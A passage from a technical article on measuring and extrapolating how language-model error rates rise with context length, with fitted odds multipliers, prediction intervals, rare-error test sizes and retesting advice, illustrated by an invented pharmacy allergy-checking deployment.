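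The mistake also leads to the wrong remedy, which is shortening the agent's history. Halving the history wouldn't help here, because the agent would still take 32 steps, and it could hurt, as in Mittal's compressed version. Splitting the work into four separate 8-step checks wouldn't help by itself, since all 32 steps would still have to succeed. Checking the work every few steps would address the cause, because the agent could correct a mistake before it affects later work. Mittal recommends such checks wherever a program can verify an intermediate result.

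Suppose an agent's context grows from 8K to 128K over 32 steps, and the error odds of each step rise with length at the rate of the document curve, by a factor of 2.7 over that range. The failure rate of the whole run is then about 48%, compared with 27.5% if the odds stay constant. This model applies the length multiplier to each step at the context length the agent has reached, and the step errors then accumulate. That is more defensible than applying a multiplier to the whole run, but it still assumes that steps fail independently and that the document curve suits the agent's kind of text.

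That second assumption is doubtful. *AgentLongBench* (2026) tests models on simulated agent histories from 32K to 4M tokens, made of dense, machine-generated tool logs. Padding made of essays or news text contains long stretches that a model can ignore, but a tool log may contain dozens of similar file names, values and error messages, many of them out of date. These resemble the competing statements that hurt performance so much in Liu's padding tests.

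### Varying steps and length separately

Researchers have begun to build agent tests that change one of these factors at a time. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) lengthens the workflow, for instance by adding prerequisites, while keeping the task's objective and the information it needs the same. *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps the task the same and enlarges the environment, so that the agent collects more text. A larger environment may also take more tool calls to search, so an analyst should record the number of steps at each size before attributing a decline to text length.

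*Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025) comes closer to the comparison that Mittal's study lacks. Researchers inserted unrelated tasks into the histories of agents that use websites, up to 150K tokens. The mix of error types showed no clear trend with length. In the worst case, an agent lost track of its original task and treated it as complete because it had finished the last inserted one. A method for drawing on the relevant parts of the history improved results at 150K for Claude 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which suggests that the added text caused some of the failures. The inserted tasks are strong distractors, though, so neutral text might do less harm.

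The distance between a fact and the step that uses it is another variable. *PACE* (2026), which examines software that discards parts of a model's working memory to save space, fixed coding sessions at 100K tokens and varied how far the definitions the model needed were from the end. It also separated failures in which the model had forgotten a definition from failures in which it recalled everything but wrote bad code. A length multiplier might reasonably apply to the forgetting but not to the bad code.

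Their control is weaker. Qwen3-8B scored 100% in an 8K session with nothing discarded, and the researchers attribute the failures in long sessions to the discarding. But those sessions were also longer than the control, and a 100K session with nothing discarded would show how much of the failure comes from length.

### What deployment logs can show

Logs from real work have the task mix, tools and context lengths that artificial tests lack, but they are easy to misread because failure can make a session long. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) hypothesizes that failed attempts take more steps because the agent gets stuck and follows unsuccessful paths. The earlier study of agent workloads found that failed runs had longer contexts for similar reasons.

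Suppose an agent succeeds on 800 of 1,000 tasks, using about 40K tokens of context each time. On the other 200, it gets stuck early and keeps retrying until the context reaches 128K. A curve fitted to these sessions would drop from 100% success at 40K to 0% at 128K, although length caused none of the failures. Comparing sessions of similar difficulty wouldn't fix this, because the extra length came after the agent got stuck.

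Logs of coding agents also tend to have gaps. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) covers real coding work with small open models. Of 492 prompts, 294 led to a recorded tool call, 144 led to a stop without one, and 54 had no machine-readable response saved. The researchers caution that these events don't establish success rates, since stopping can be the right action. Compaction, in which software replaces a long history with a shorter version, occurred in six subtasks that the main agent had handed to helper agents. None of the six finished, and one had a "pass" label that contradicted other checks. Compaction happens in long sessions, which may already be going badly, so six failures without a comparison group don't show that compaction was the cause.

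*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a search of the agent's visible reasoning for a piece of guidance from the system prompt, about twenty turns later. The guidance appeared in none of 1,705 blocks of reasoning across 199 sessions. The agent may have forgotten it, but an agent can follow an instruction without mentioning it, and the author did not compare the count with earlier turns. The author bases the claim on published experiments and offers the sessions only as an illustration.

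Evidence on shortening real histories is mixed for a similar reason. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) cites a finding that a coding agent solved as many tasks with old tool results hidden as with them replaced by summaries, and that hiding them cost roughly half as much as keeping everything. The finding doesn't establish that the agent would solve as many tasks with either method as with the full history, and hiding old tool results removes different information than Mittal's window does.

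For a risk model, a log is still the right source for the distribution of context lengths and step counts in actual use, the share of sessions that undergo compaction and, if someone verifies the outcomes, the overall failure rate. It can also show where a controlled test is most needed.

*ContextEcho* (2026) offers a way to turn logs into such a test. It collected 57 long sessions from two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, copied the context at several points in each session, including before and after compaction, and gave the model the same probes at each copy. It measured changes in the model's persona, or manner, rather than its accuracy. The pharmacy could use the same design with a fixed set of allergy questions with known answers, asked at 8K, 32K and 128K tokens of a real agent session. Using the same questions at every point prevents stuck sessions from changing which questions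 are asked, but the later contexts would still contain more errors and abandoned attempts. To separate the effect of those from the effect of length, the analyst could replace the failed attempts in some copies with ordinary text of the same number of tokens and ask again.

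## Fitting a multiplier and stating its uncertainty

With error rates at several lengths, an analyst can choose a formula to convert them into a multiplier, then estimate how wrong that multiplier could be for an untested model or length. Published data rule out some formulas for some tasks. They also show that a formula can predict new models reasonably well at the tested lengths and still fail badly beyond them.

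### What each formula assumes

Some formulas are easiest to state in terms of the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of accuracy. An accuracy of 100% gives a loss of 0, 50% gives 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. In the table, L is the context length and L0 is the baseline length.

| Form | Formula | Effect of doubling the length | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate per token (exponential) | loss = c·L | The loss doubles | 1 |
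| Straight line in log odds | ln(error odds) = a + b·log2(L/L0) | The error odds rise by the same factor each time | 2 |
| Super-linear collapse | for example, loss = c·L^k with k above 1 | The loss more than doubles | 2 |
| Floor | error rate = f × (a rate that follows one of the other forms) | Errors rise until they reach f, the error rate of pure guessing | 3, or 2 if f is known |
| Step or hinge | constant up to some length, then a jump or a new slope | Nothing, until the break | 3 |

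An analyst needs more lengths than parameters to test a form.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, tested four models at eight lengths, enough to compare the forms. In one task, the model received a list of random key-value pairs and had to return the value for one key. The table shows how Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, performed from 2K tokens up. The last two columns compare each row with the one above it.

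| Length | Accuracy | Loss | Loss multiplied by | Error odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2K | 98% | 0.02 | | |
| 4K | 95% | 0.05 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 8K | 88% | 0.13 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 16K | 66% | 0.42 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 32K | 24% | 1.43 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 64K | 1% | 4.61 | 3.2 | 31 |
| 128K | 1% | 4.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The loss roughly triples with each doubling of length up to 64K, which is super-linear growth with k near 1.6, and then stops growing because accuracy has reached the floor. The table fits neither a constant error rate per token, which would put a 2 in every row of the loss column, nor a straight line in log odds, which would put the same number in every row of the last column.

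The other three models don't follow this formula on the same task. GPT-4o scored 100% at every length. Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% up to 32K, then 91% at 64K and 15% at 128K, which looks like a hinge. GPT-4o mini was also nearly perfect up to 32K, then fell to 86% at 64K and 60% at 128K.

Xu and colleagues assumed super-linear growth, rather than fitting it, in a proof about when software should split a long text into chunks, send each chunk to a model and merge the answers. If each chunk has a bounded loss, the total loss of the chunked system grows in proportion to the text's length. A single model whose loss grows faster must eventually do worse, even if it is the stronger model. The choice of formula therefore affects what the analyst recommends. With a constant error rate per token, splitting gains nothing, because eight chunks of 16K tokens have the same total loss as one input of 128K.

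Their arithmetic task, finding the Kth largest or smallest number in a list, shows how much the conclusion depends on the baseline. GPT-4o got a third of these questions wrong at 1K tokens. Its loss at 64K was only 1.5 times as large, and doubling the length to 128K multiplied that loss by 1.8, which is slower than linear growth. But if the analyst first subtracts the loss at 1K, which has little to do with length, the same doubling multiplies the remaining loss by 3.3, which is faster than linear growth. A formula for a difficult task needs a separate term for baseline difficulty, such as *a* in the log-odds line.

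### Fits to the length of the reply

The constant-error form, applied to the tokens a model writes, is the geometric law that Mittal fitted to agents' steps. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 100-token reply is entirely correct 37% of the time.

*LongProc* (Ye, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared this form with results on a benchmark in which models follow a fixed procedure and write out every step. The paper projected accuracy on long replies from accuracy on short ones, assuming a constant error rate per entry. Most models did worse than projected. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tasks, following a route between cities and tracking what a character in a story believes.

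In the published scores for the route task, GPT-4o got 98% of routes right when the reply was about 0.5K tokens long. At a constant error rate per token, it would have got 79% right at 5.8K tokens, but it got 34%. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same calculation gives 70%, but it scored 81%.

Early mistakes that spoil later entries don't fully explain GPT-4o's gap. When Ye and colleagues filled in the correct text for the earlier quarters of a reply and scored only the next quarter, accuracy still fell in the later quarters, so the error rate per entry was rising even when nothing before it was wrong. In the route task, the input also grew from 1.2K tokens to 12K, so reply length may not be the only cause.

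Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, criticize the constant-error form from the other direction. They argue that replies hold up better than it predicts, because only a few tokens carry most of the risk. They divide a reply of *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, such as facts and logical steps that depend on distant text, and the rest:

probability that the reply is correct ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

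Here e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two kinds of token. Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_non to shrink towards zero as the context grows, and they cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If e_non does shrink this way, accuracy depends mostly on how *k* grows. If *k* grows with the logarithm of *n*, accuracy falls as a power of length, which is much slower than exponential decay. If *k* stops growing, accuracy levels off.

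Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured *k*, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark, so the formula is untested and their predicted curves are not fitted to data. The route task is also evidence against a constant e_key. Every step of a route is a key decision, so *k* grows in proportion to *n*, and with a constant e_key the formula gives exponential decay at worst. GPT-4o declined faster than that, so its error rate on key decisions must have risen.

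In the pharmacy case, the reply is a line or two and contains perhaps one key decision, so its length can explain little of the decline. The analyst has to model how the error rate on that decision changes with the length of the record, and can't get that curve from either paper's results on long replies.

### Where guessing sets a floor

A log-odds line with no floor does not account for guessing. This matters most for models that already score near the guessing rate, which is 50% on a question with two answers, such as safe or unsafe.

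For example, Guo and Guo (2026), in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering*, gave models a log of access permissions that had been granted, withdrawn and reinstated, and asked whether a service may act now. The table shows fits to two models' scores with and without a floor at 50%.

| Model | Score at 256 events | Score at 1,024 events | Odds multiplier per doubling, no floor | With a floor at 50% |
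|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% | 87% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85% | 52% | 2.3 | 7.5 |

The floor hardly matters for gpt-oss-120b, which scores well above chance, but it more than triples the multiplier for QwQ-32B. Without a floor, the line also predicts that QwQ-32B would be wrong 68% of the time at 2,048 events, which is worse than chance. The figure of 7.5 is fragile too, since it would be 5.2 if the score at 1,024 events had been 54%. An analyst should therefore fix the floor from the task's design and give little weight to points close to it.

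Guo and Guo also varied what made the log longer. For two Qwen models, adding up to 14 more updates about the permission in question barely changed their ability to tell valid requests from invalid ones. Adding events about other permissions clearly reduced that ability, as did lengthening the log. Token count is therefore only one candidate for the horizontal axis. For the pharmacy, the number of entries about other drugs might predict errors better than token count.

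### A worked fit with 26 models

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios* has accuracy scores for 26 models at 32K and 128K tokens. Two lengths are enough to fit only the simplest functional forms. If the error rate per token were constant, the loss would quadruple between these lengths, but it grew that much only for GLM 4.5 and GLM 4.5 Air. It grew more slowly for the other 24 models, so a log-odds line is a more reasonable starting point.

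For GLM 4.6, the error rate rose from 6.74% to 14.19%. The steps are:

1. The error odds at 32K are 6.74 / 93.26, or 0.0723.
2. The error odds at 128K are 14.19 / 85.81, or 0.1654.
3. The ratio is 2.29, and its natural logarithm is 0.83.

The same steps give a log ratio for every model:

| Family | Log of the error-odds ratio, 32K to 128K |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 0.61, V3.1 0.80 |
| MiniMax | M2 0.88, M2.1 1.39 |
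| GLM | 4.5 1.68, 4.5 Air 1.56, 4.6 0.83, 4.7 0.25 |
| Qwen3 | Next 80B 0.75, Coder 480B 0.95, 235B 0.84, 235B 8-bit 0.67, 30B 0.42, Coder 30B 0.67, 4B 0.96 |
| Llama | 4 Maverick 1.29, 4 Scout 0.77, 3.1 405B 1.38, 3.1 70B 1.16, 3.3 70B 1.17, 3.1 8B 0.40, 3.2 3B 0.50, 3.2 1B −0.19 |
| Granite 4.0 | Small 0.42, Micro 0.33, Tiny 0.60 |

The mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation is 0.44. Raising *e* to the power 0.81 gives a typical multiplier of 2.25. The step from 32K to 128K is two doublings, so the multiplier per doubling is the square root of 2.25, or 1.5.

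### Confidence intervals and prediction intervals

The 26 models support two ranges, and a risk model usually needs the wider one. The narrower one, a confidence interval, measures the uncertainty in the average. The standard error of the mean is 0.436 / √26, or 0.086. With 26 models, the 95% interval extends 2.06 standard errors each way, from 0.63 to 0.99 on the log scale, which corresponds to an average multiplier between about 1.9 and 2.7.

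A prediction interval shows where one new model is likely to fall. It has to include the spread between models as well as the uncertainty in the average:

0.81 ± 2.06 × 0.436 × √(1 + 1/26) = 0.81 ± 0.92

The prediction interval runs from −0.10 to 1.73 on the log scale, which gives multipliers from 0.9 to 5.6. Testing more models would shrink the confidence interval towards a single number, but the prediction interval would stay wide. Even with 1,000 equally varied models, it would run from about 1.0 to 5.3.

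Suppose a new model has a nominal error rate of 1% at 32K. Its odds of error are 0.0101, and multiplying them by 2.25 gives a predicted error rate of 2.2% at 128K. The prediction interval gives a range of 0.9% to 5.4%. The confidence interval would give 1.9% to 2.6%, which is far too narrow for a model nobody has tested at 128K. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst should draw the log multiplier from a distribution with the spread of the prediction interval, raise *e* to that power and multiply the odds by the result.

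The example of 1% is also outside the data. The lowest error rate at 32K among the 26 models was 2.6%, and the multiplier varied with the starting accuracy:

| Accuracy at 32K | Models | Typical odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 9 | 2.9 |
| 60% to 90% | 11 | 2.3 |
| Below 60% | 6 | 1.4 |

A company that wants a model with a 1% error rate would choose from the nine models in the top row. Fitted to those models alone, the multiplier is 2.9, with a prediction interval of 1.2 to 7.1. The predicted error rate at 128K is then 2.9%, with a range of 1.2% to 6.7%. The higher multiplier may be partly luck, since a model that happened to score well at 32K gets a low baseline and so a high multiplier. But a safeguard based on the average of all 26 models would understate the risk for the best ones.

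### Testing the fit on families it has not seen

The simplest held-out test, leaving out one model at a time, would be too easy here because a closely related model often stays in the data. For example, the set includes both Qwen3 235B and an 8-bit copy of it. A harder test is to leave out a whole family, fit to the other five and check whether the prediction interval contains the missing models.

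| Family left out | Multiplier fitted on the rest | 95% prediction interval | Actual multipliers | Models inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.87 to 5.9 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2 of 2 |
| MiniMax | 2.2 | 0.87 to 5.5 | 2.4 to 4.0 | 2 of 2 |
| GLM | 2.1 | 0.95 to 4.8 | 1.3 to 5.4 | 3 of 4 |
| Qwen3 | 2.3 | 0.78 to 6.8 | 1.5 to 2.6 | 7 of 7 |
| Llama | 2.3 | 0.95 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 4.0 | 7 of 8 |
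| Granite | 2.4 | 0.93 to 6.0 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 3 of 3 |

The intervals contain 24 of the 26 models, or 92%, close to the nominal 95%. They miss GLM 4.5 and Llama 3.2 1B. The GLM 4.5 miss is more serious, because the fit on the other families predicts an error rate of 5.4% at 128K and the actual rate was 12.6%. Coverage is high partly because the intervals span a factor of five or more, which may be too wide to inform a decision.

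Guo and Guo recorded their prediction in advance, as in the pharmacy example, but they predicted the accuracy of a memory store too small to hold every current permission. Their formula was accurate to within 0.02 on average. It describes a store that discards old entries, though, so its success doesn't carry over to a model that reads the whole log.

### Testing the fit at 200K tokens

Eleven of the 26 models also have scores at 200K, which the fit did not use. For each one, the analyst can extend the model's own line from 32K and 128K to 200K. The distance from 32K to 200K is 2.64 doublings, compared with 2 from 32K to 128K, so the log ratio grows by a factor of 1.32. GLM 4.6's log ratio of 0.83 becomes 1.09, which multiplies its baseline odds of error by 2.99, from 0.0723 to 0.216. The predicted accuracy is 82%.

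| Model | Predicted accuracy at 200K | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 85.0% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 74.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 75.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3 235B 8-bit | 76.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 67.0% | 65.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 43.8% | 46.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 82.0% | 57.1% |
| GLM 4.6 | 82.2% | 37.7% |

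Nine predictions are within 8 points of the actual error rate and miss by 3.5 points on average. The two GLM predictions are off by 25 and 45 points. For GLM 4.6, the predicted error rate was 18% and the actual rate was 62%.

Another simple formula would not have helped. A straight line through each GLM model's accuracy against tokens gives 80% and 81% at 200K. A baseline loss plus a constant error rate per token gives 81% for both. Any gentle curve through the points at 32K and 128K gives a similar answer, because those two points show no sign of the collapse.

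The prediction interval has the same weakness. Starting from a model's measured score at 128K, the fit predicts that the error odds will rise by a factor of 1.3 by 200K, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.74. GLM 4.7 and GLM 4.6 fell outside the interval, with factors of 3.7 and 10.0, while the other nine models fell inside it, with factors between 1.1 and 1.73.

The interval was so narrow because it measures only how much slopes differ between models from 32K to 128K. It doesn't include uncertainty about whether each line continues beyond that range. Each model has only two points, so its line passes through both and leaves no residuals that could show a bend.

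Starting from the 32K scores gives a wider interval for 200K, from a factor of 0.87 to 9.8. The interval includes GLM 4.7's 4.8-fold rise only because the slopes vary so much between models, and it still excludes GLM 4.6's 23-fold rise.

Testing more lengths doesn't solve the problem if they all lie below the break, because a line can fit them closely and still extrapolate badly. In the arithmetic task, a log-odds line fitted to GPT-4o mini's scores at the six lengths from 1K to 32K stays within 2 percentage points of each score. But it predicts 43% accuracy at 128K, where the model scored 11%.

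The analyst could give collapse a separate branch in the risk model, with its own probability, but there are few data for estimating that probability. Two of the eleven models collapsed, a rate of 18% with a 95% interval from about 2% to 52%, and both were from the same family.

### A model with separate slopes for each model and task

The worked fit treats every model's measured slope as equally reliable and ignores the task. A hierarchical model, which estimates each slope and the spread between slopes together, handles both:

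logit(error) = a + b·log2(L/L0)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the error odds. Each combination of model and task has its own *a*, measured at the baseline length. The slope *b* is the sum of an overall average, an adjustment for the model and an adjustment for the task. The analyst assumes that the adjustments come from bell curves centred on zero and estimates the widths of those curves in the fit. The widths determine the prediction interval for a new model or task. The analyst can also add an adjustment shared by all the models in a family.

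In the RIKER example, the average slope is 0.41 per doubling, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between models. That spread is slightly larger than the real variation between models because it includes measurement noise in each score. A hierarchical fit separates the real variation from the noise if the analyst supplies the number of right and wrong answers for each score.

The model also shows how much weight to give a small test. Suppose the pharmacy chain can test only 100 questions at each length, and its model gets 4 wrong at 8K tokens and 10 wrong at 128K. This test alone gives an odds multiplier of 2.7, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 8.8. If the analyst treats the chain's model as another member of the RIKER group, the combined estimate puts about two-thirds of the weight on the chain's own test and one-third on the other models. The multiplier becomes 3.3, with an interval from 1.2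 to 8.7. With 500 questions at each length and the same error rates, including the other models moves the estimate only from 2.7 to 2.8.

This borrowing is reasonable only if the pharmacy's task resembles the RIKER questions and the slope between 8K and 32K matches the slope between 32K and 128K. The data cover only two lengths, so they can't confirm the second condition.

The task adjustment needs data from several tasks because slopes differ so much between them. For the 26 models, changing only the failure event, to answers invented about things the documents don't mention, lowers the typical multiplier from 2.25 to 1.2, with a prediction interval from 0.5 to 3.3. An analyst with two tasks can estimate each one's slope but can say almost nothing about how much slopes vary across tasks in general, and so can't give a credible interval for a third.

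### Weaknesses of the worked example

The RIKER fit is a demonstration, and several features of the data limit what an analyst can take from it.

- **Temperature.** Choosing the best temperature separately for each length lowers the baseline error rate. If a model scores 92% at its best setting and 91% at the one a company uses, while its 128K score stays the same, the multiplier drops from 2.25 to about 2.0.
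- **Related models.** The confidence interval counts 26 independent models, but they come from six families whose members share designs and probably training data. If the analyst averages each family first and treats the six averages as the data, the interval for the typical multiplier widens from 1.9–2.7 to 1.7–3.0.
- **Two lengths.** The data can't show whether the log-odds line is the right shape, and they say nothing about lengths below 32K. The pharmacy's baseline is 8K, so using the factor of 1.5 per doubling there is an extrapolation too.
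- **Harder questions.** The multiplier of 2.25 probably includes the added difficulty of combining more documents in longer inputs, so a company whose questions stay the same may see a smaller one.
- **Open models only.** All 26 are open-weight models. Commercial models such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 may have a different average and a different spread, so even the wide interval of 0.9 to 5.6 doesn't necessarily cover them.

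## Deciding when to use the multiplier and when to measure again

A multiplier that could be anything from 0.9 to 5.6 can't certify a safeguard, but it can rule out a model that would fail even at 0.9. Whether a fit is good enough depends on the decision that uses it. The analyst has four options:

| Option | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Use the fitted multiplier | The input length is inside the tested range, the setup hasn't changed since the test, the curve has no confirmed cliff or reversal, the multiplier predicted errors on questions outside the fit, and both ends of its range lead to the same decision |
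| Use a wide range, for screening only | The multiplier comes from other models or an older version, and a proper test will follow before deployment |
| Limit the input length | Inputs run past a cliff or beyond the longest tested length, and the company has another way to handle the long ones |
| Test at the operating length | The decision changes somewhere inside the multiplier's range, or the errors that matter are rarer than any in the fit, or the system is an agent |

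If nothing has changed since the test, the fitted multiplier saves little work, because the company has already measured both ends of the range and the multiplier spares it only the measurements in between. Reusing the multiplier for the next model version would save much more work, but the evidence supports using it there for screening at most.

### An invented deployment

The numbers in this example are invented. The pharmacy chain has retested its current model with 500 fresh questions at each of five lengths from 8K to 128K tokens. The odds multiplier at 128K is 2.7, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The analyst then used the fitted line to predict 27 wrong answers in a new batch of 300 questions at 96K, and the model got 30 wrong.

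As before, 200 prescriptions a year would injure the patient, the pharmacist misses 10% of those that the model misses, and the chain will accept three injuries. Of the 200, 130 come with records of about 8K tokens, 45 with records between 8K and 128K, and 25 with longer ones.

**Records up to 128K.** The short records account for 130 × 0.04 × 0.10, or 0.5 injuries a year. The analyst treats all 45 middle records as if they were 128K long, which gives an error rate of 6% to 16% and adds 0.3 to 0.7 injuries. The total of 0.8 to 1.2 is well under the limit, so the fitted multiplier is good enough, even though the top of its range is almost three times the bottom.

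**Records over 128K tokens.** The chain has no test results at this length. If the model missed every allergy in these 25 records, they would add 2.5 injuries and raise the total to 3.7, so the analyst can't ignore them. The chain limits the model to 128K tokens and has two pharmacists read anything longer without it. If each independently misses 10%, those records add about 0.25 injuries, and the total stays between 1.0 and 1.5.

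The limit has to apply to the whole input, including instructions, and the software has to count tokens before each call. Otherwise the software may cut the record to fit and return a confident answer based only on the part that remains. Splitting a long record into pieces is cheaper than using two pharmacists, but it can separate a reaction in one note from the drug named in another.

**Choosing a new model.** The chain tests two candidates at 8K only. The cheaper one gets 25% wrong, which would cause 3.25 injuries a year on the short records alone, so the chain rejects it without a long test. The other is the next version of the current model and gets 3% wrong. The analyst applies multipliers from 1.1 to 4.5, a wide range based on how much multipliers changed between earlier pairs of versions, and estimates 0.5 to 0.9 injuries a year for records up to 128K. That estimate justifies a long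 test but not deployment, because the range doesn't allow for a collapse like GLM 4.6's.

**Specialist clinics.** The chain then buys a group of clinics with 300 dangerous prescriptions a year, nearly all with records close to 128K. For the new version, the same wide range gives 1.0 to 3.7 injuries, a range that includes the limit. So the analyst tests the new version on 1,000 questions at 128K, built from the clinics' own records. It gets 70 wrong, an error rate of 5.6% to 8.8%. Using this measured rate instead of a multiplier, the analyst estimates 1.7 to 2.6 injuries a year.

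### What the tests cost

The 1M-token inputs make up about 45% of the roughly 1,711 million input tokens that ATLAS uses per model. Leaving them out barely changes the ranking of the 26 models (the rank correlation is 0.997). Testing only at 128K, for 14.5% of the cost, still gives a correlation of 0.977, although five models move by two or more places. Huang and colleagues recommend this shortcut for screening new releases, catching regressions during development and narrowing a list of candidates.

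The shortcut misses sharp performance drops at longer lengths. A high rank correlation is also weak evidence about a multiplier, because a model's error odds can triple without changing its rank if the models ranked near it decline too.

Longer inputs quickly account for most of the cost. Based on the totals in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios*, one run of the test used about 10 million input tokens at 32K, 49 million at 128K and 87 million at 200K.

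A company testing one task needs far fewer tokens than ATLAS used. If the pharmacy asks 2,000 questions at 8K and 500 at 128K, it uses 80 million tokens, under 5% of the ATLAS total. At error rates of several per cent and lengths up to 128K, a new test takes so few tokens that relying on an old multiplier is hard to justify. Token use becomes an obstacle at lengths of 1M, where 500 questions take 500 million tokens, and when errors are rare.

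### Errors too rare to count

A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which *RubricWorld* (2026), a method for improving the instructions of automated graders, states in its general form:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

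*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the usual approximation for the upper bound on the error rate after *n* error-free questions, 3/*n*. Most ATLAS tests use about 100 questions at each length, so even an error-free result can't support a claim that the error rate is below 3%. A claim of 0.6% needs 500 error-free questions, and a claim of 1 in 1,000 needs about 3,000.

Small tests often pass models that should fail. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true rate of 1 harmful reply in 1,000 would give no harmful replies on a 313-prompt benchmark 73% of the time. Even on the review's largest prompt set, with 2,100 prompts, the model would give none about 12% of the time.

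These figures assume independent questions. In ATLAS, several retrieval questions share the same long text, and Huang and colleagues widen their confidence intervals to account for this. If the pharmacy wrote 3,000 questions about only 100 records, and the model tended to get all the questions about a record right or all of them wrong, the test could give little more information than 100 independent questions.

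Estimating a multiplier also requires comparing two rates, which takes more questions than bounding one rate. The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate at the 5% significance level.

| Error rate, baseline and long input | Questions per length | Input tokens at 8K and 128K combined |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 | 75 million |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 315 million |
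| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 3.2 billion |

The last row costs almost twice as much as the whole ATLAS protocol, for one task and two lengths.

Hardly anyone has measured multipliers at these levels. The RIKER fit started from error rates of 2.6% or more, and the study's lowest rate of invented answers was 1.19%, for GLM 4.5 at 32K. GLM 4.5's rate rose to 3.19% at 128K, an odds multiplier of 2.7, but each figure comes from the setting that produced the fewest invented answers at that length. Only two of the 35 models had rates below 5% at 32K, and none of the 11 tested at 200K had rates below 10%.

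Applying a multiplier measured on common errors to rare ones is a guess that could be wrong in either direction. Multipliers in the RIKER data were larger for more accurate models, which suggests that rare errors may grow faster with length. But if the last few errors come from ambiguous questions, they may not grow at all.

A short test plus a multiplier can also give a weaker bound than a small direct test. Suppose a model makes no errors on 500 questions at 8K, so its error rate there is at most 0.6%. With a multiplier as high as 4.5, the bound at 128K is 2.6%. About 115 error-free questions at 128K would support the same bound without a multiplier, but they would use 15 million tokens, compared with 4 million for the short test.

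Several methods reduce the number of questions for rare errors:

- **Take cases away from the model.** *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* combines testing with proof. If a proof covers everything except a share *w* of the cases, testing has to cover only that share. Suppose a simple program in the pharmacy reliably matches coded allergies in 90% of records, and the model handles the other 10%. An overall rate of 1 in 1,000 then requires the model to stay below 1% on its share, which takes about 300 error-free questions instead of 3,000.
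- **Test where failures concentrate.** *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that model failures follow patterns, and it samples more heavily from the failure-prone cases. Its tests used templates of school mathematics problems and three small models. The analyst has to weight the results back to the real mix of cases, and the failure-prone cases at 8K may differ from those at 128K.
- **Extrapolate from conditions that make failure common.** *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) came within a factor of three of the true rate in 30 of 35 main cases. That is useful for screening, but a factor of three is as large as a typical length multiplier.

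Scoring errors matter more as real errors become rarer. If a model judge wrongly fails 1% of correct replies, it will flag about 33 of 3,000 replies when only 3 contain real errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a true failure rate exceeds a limit while allowing for the judge's mistakes. The pharmacy can also have a person read every flagged reply, though this doesn't find errors the judge passed.

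### When to measure again

Each of these changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | Smallest useful test |
|---|---|
| New model version | Old and new versions at the baseline, the longest length and one length between |
| New vendor, serving software, chips or numerical precision | Baseline and longest length |
| New prompt, reasoning setting, temperature or reply limit | Baseline and longest length |
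| New kind of question or a different mix of questions | A separate curve for each new kind |
| Inputs beyond the tested range | The new length and one between it and the old maximum |

Testing only at the baseline isn't enough for any of them. MiniMax M2.1, for example, made fewer errors than its predecessor at 32K but more at 128K.

Official guidance covers how to run these tests more fully than when to run them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for outside evaluators. It builds on a US draft announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The network's document doesn't set a schedule for retesting after a model changes, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

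Several of its recommendations still apply to a length multiplier. Evaluators should use the same scoring rules and graders whenever they compare versions. They should also start with a small run and compare it with the developer's published scores, because vendors may serve the same model with a different context length or lower precision. Evaluators who adjust a prompt should report results on questions they didn't use to adjust it. If the pharmacy rewrites its prompt to fix mistakes on its 500 test questions, it needs new questions to measure the new multiplier.

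Other guidance recommends testing the whole application. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority does so in its voluntary guidelines, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). In August, NIST (2026) introduced a draft framework for assessing AI systems in their particular uses. For the pharmacy, testing the whole application would mean testing the model together with the prompt and the software that assembles the record.

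### What to record and what to watch

NAAIMES advises evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, vendor, code version, prompt templates, and inference and scoring settings. A length multiplier needs a few more entries. For the pharmacy's invented example, the record might look like this:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
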